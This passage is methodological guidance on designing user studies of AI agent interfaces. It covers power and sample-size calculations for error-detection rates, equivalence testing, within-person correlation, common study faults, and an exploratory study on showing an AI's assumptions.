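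Researchers can combine the two methods. Every participant starts from the same saved state, with the same flawed or sound plan, and the agent runs live once they approve or change it. The researchers can then rerun each participant's final plan several times to see whether that person was lucky. The study should run in a test environment, so that the agent doesn't send a real email to forty people when a participant misses an error.

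### How many people to test

The hints in the data analysis experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 13 in 36 task episodes with the chat and 8 in 36 with Stepwise, give an idea of the numbers required. If each hint marks a different episode with an undetected error, the rates were 36% and 22%. To detect a difference of this size, the number of independent episodes needed with each interface is about

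n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 13/36 and p₂ = 8/36,

n = 7.85 × (0.231 + 0.173) / 0.139² ≈ 165

The observed difference was 14 percentage points in favour of Stepwise, but its 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 35 points in favour of Stepwise to 7 points against it. With only 36 episodes per interface, a real difference of 14 points would reach significance about a quarter of the time, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the interfaces do not differ.

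Showing that two interfaces are about equally good requires a different test. Researchers first decide how large a disadvantage would matter, then check whether the data rule out one that large. Yang and colleagues did this in an automated test without users. Over 35 pairs of runs, TaskVM's success rate was 5.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent acting directly on the screen, but the lower bound on the difference meant that TaskVM could be as much as 8.6 points worse. This rules out a disadvantage of 10 points, the limit in their protocol, but not one of 7.5 or 5. If two interfaces both miss 30% of errors, ruling out a 10-point disadvantage with 80% power takes about 260 independent episodes per interface.

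Episodes from the same person are not independent, because someone who checks carefully in one task will probably do so in the next. If each person does m tasks with an interface, the researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)r − mq

where r is the correlation between one person's results on two tasks with the same interface, and q is the correlation between their results with different interfaces. If each person uses only one interface, q is 0. The correlations in this table are invented, and a real study would estimate them from a pilot.

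| Design | r | q | Flawed tasks per interface | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task per person | – | – | 165 | 330 |
| Two tasks per person, all with one interface | 0.3 | 0 | 216 | 216 |
| Two tasks per person with each interface | 0.3 | 0.3 | 116 | 58 |
| The same, but results differ more between interfaces | 0.3 | 0.1 | 182 | 91 |

Having everyone use both interfaces reduces the number of participants needed most when careful users are equally careful with both. The reduction is smaller if some people do much better with one interface and others with the other. These numbers cover only flawed tasks. With an equal number of sound tasks, each of the 58 people would do eight tasks. At 15 minutes each, the tasks would take two hours, plus training, so the researchers may have to use shorter tasks or split the work over two sessions.

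### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Ratings of the new interface fall in later sessions | Test people again after a week or more of use |
| Experimenter hints | Nearly everyone finishes, but some needed help | Score the result before giving any hint |
| Tasks that always need help | The agent never succeeds alone | Add sound work, and count how often users spoil it |
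| Tasks too easy to fail | Nearly everyone succeeds with both interfaces | Try the tasks with the chat first, and replace the easiest |
| Questionnaires alone | Ratings improve, but nobody has checked the results | Grade the finished work |
| Short sessions | People are still getting faster when the session ends | Give more practice, and analyse later tasks separately |

In a short study, people may rate an interface highly because it is new, and perform worse than they eventually would because they haven't learned it yet. The study could therefore show higher ratings without better results even if the interface would improve results after a month of use. A longer study might instead show that the higher ratings disappear and the results never improve.

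A small study can be a sensible first step even if it has several of these faults. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) tested a tool that shows users an AI's assumptions before it creates an image, story or video. Eight people from the researchers' institution saw a ten-minute demonstration, then used the tool for half an hour on a task of their choice. The study had no comparison interface, so participants compared the tool from memory with the ones they normally used. Six of the eight said it gave them more control.

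Wang and Pushkarna call their findings exploratory. They deliberately measured felt agency, arguing that it does not reliably track how much a person contributes. The ratings therefore cannot show whether participants had more influence over what the AI made. One participant chose from the tool's options at every step but by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.
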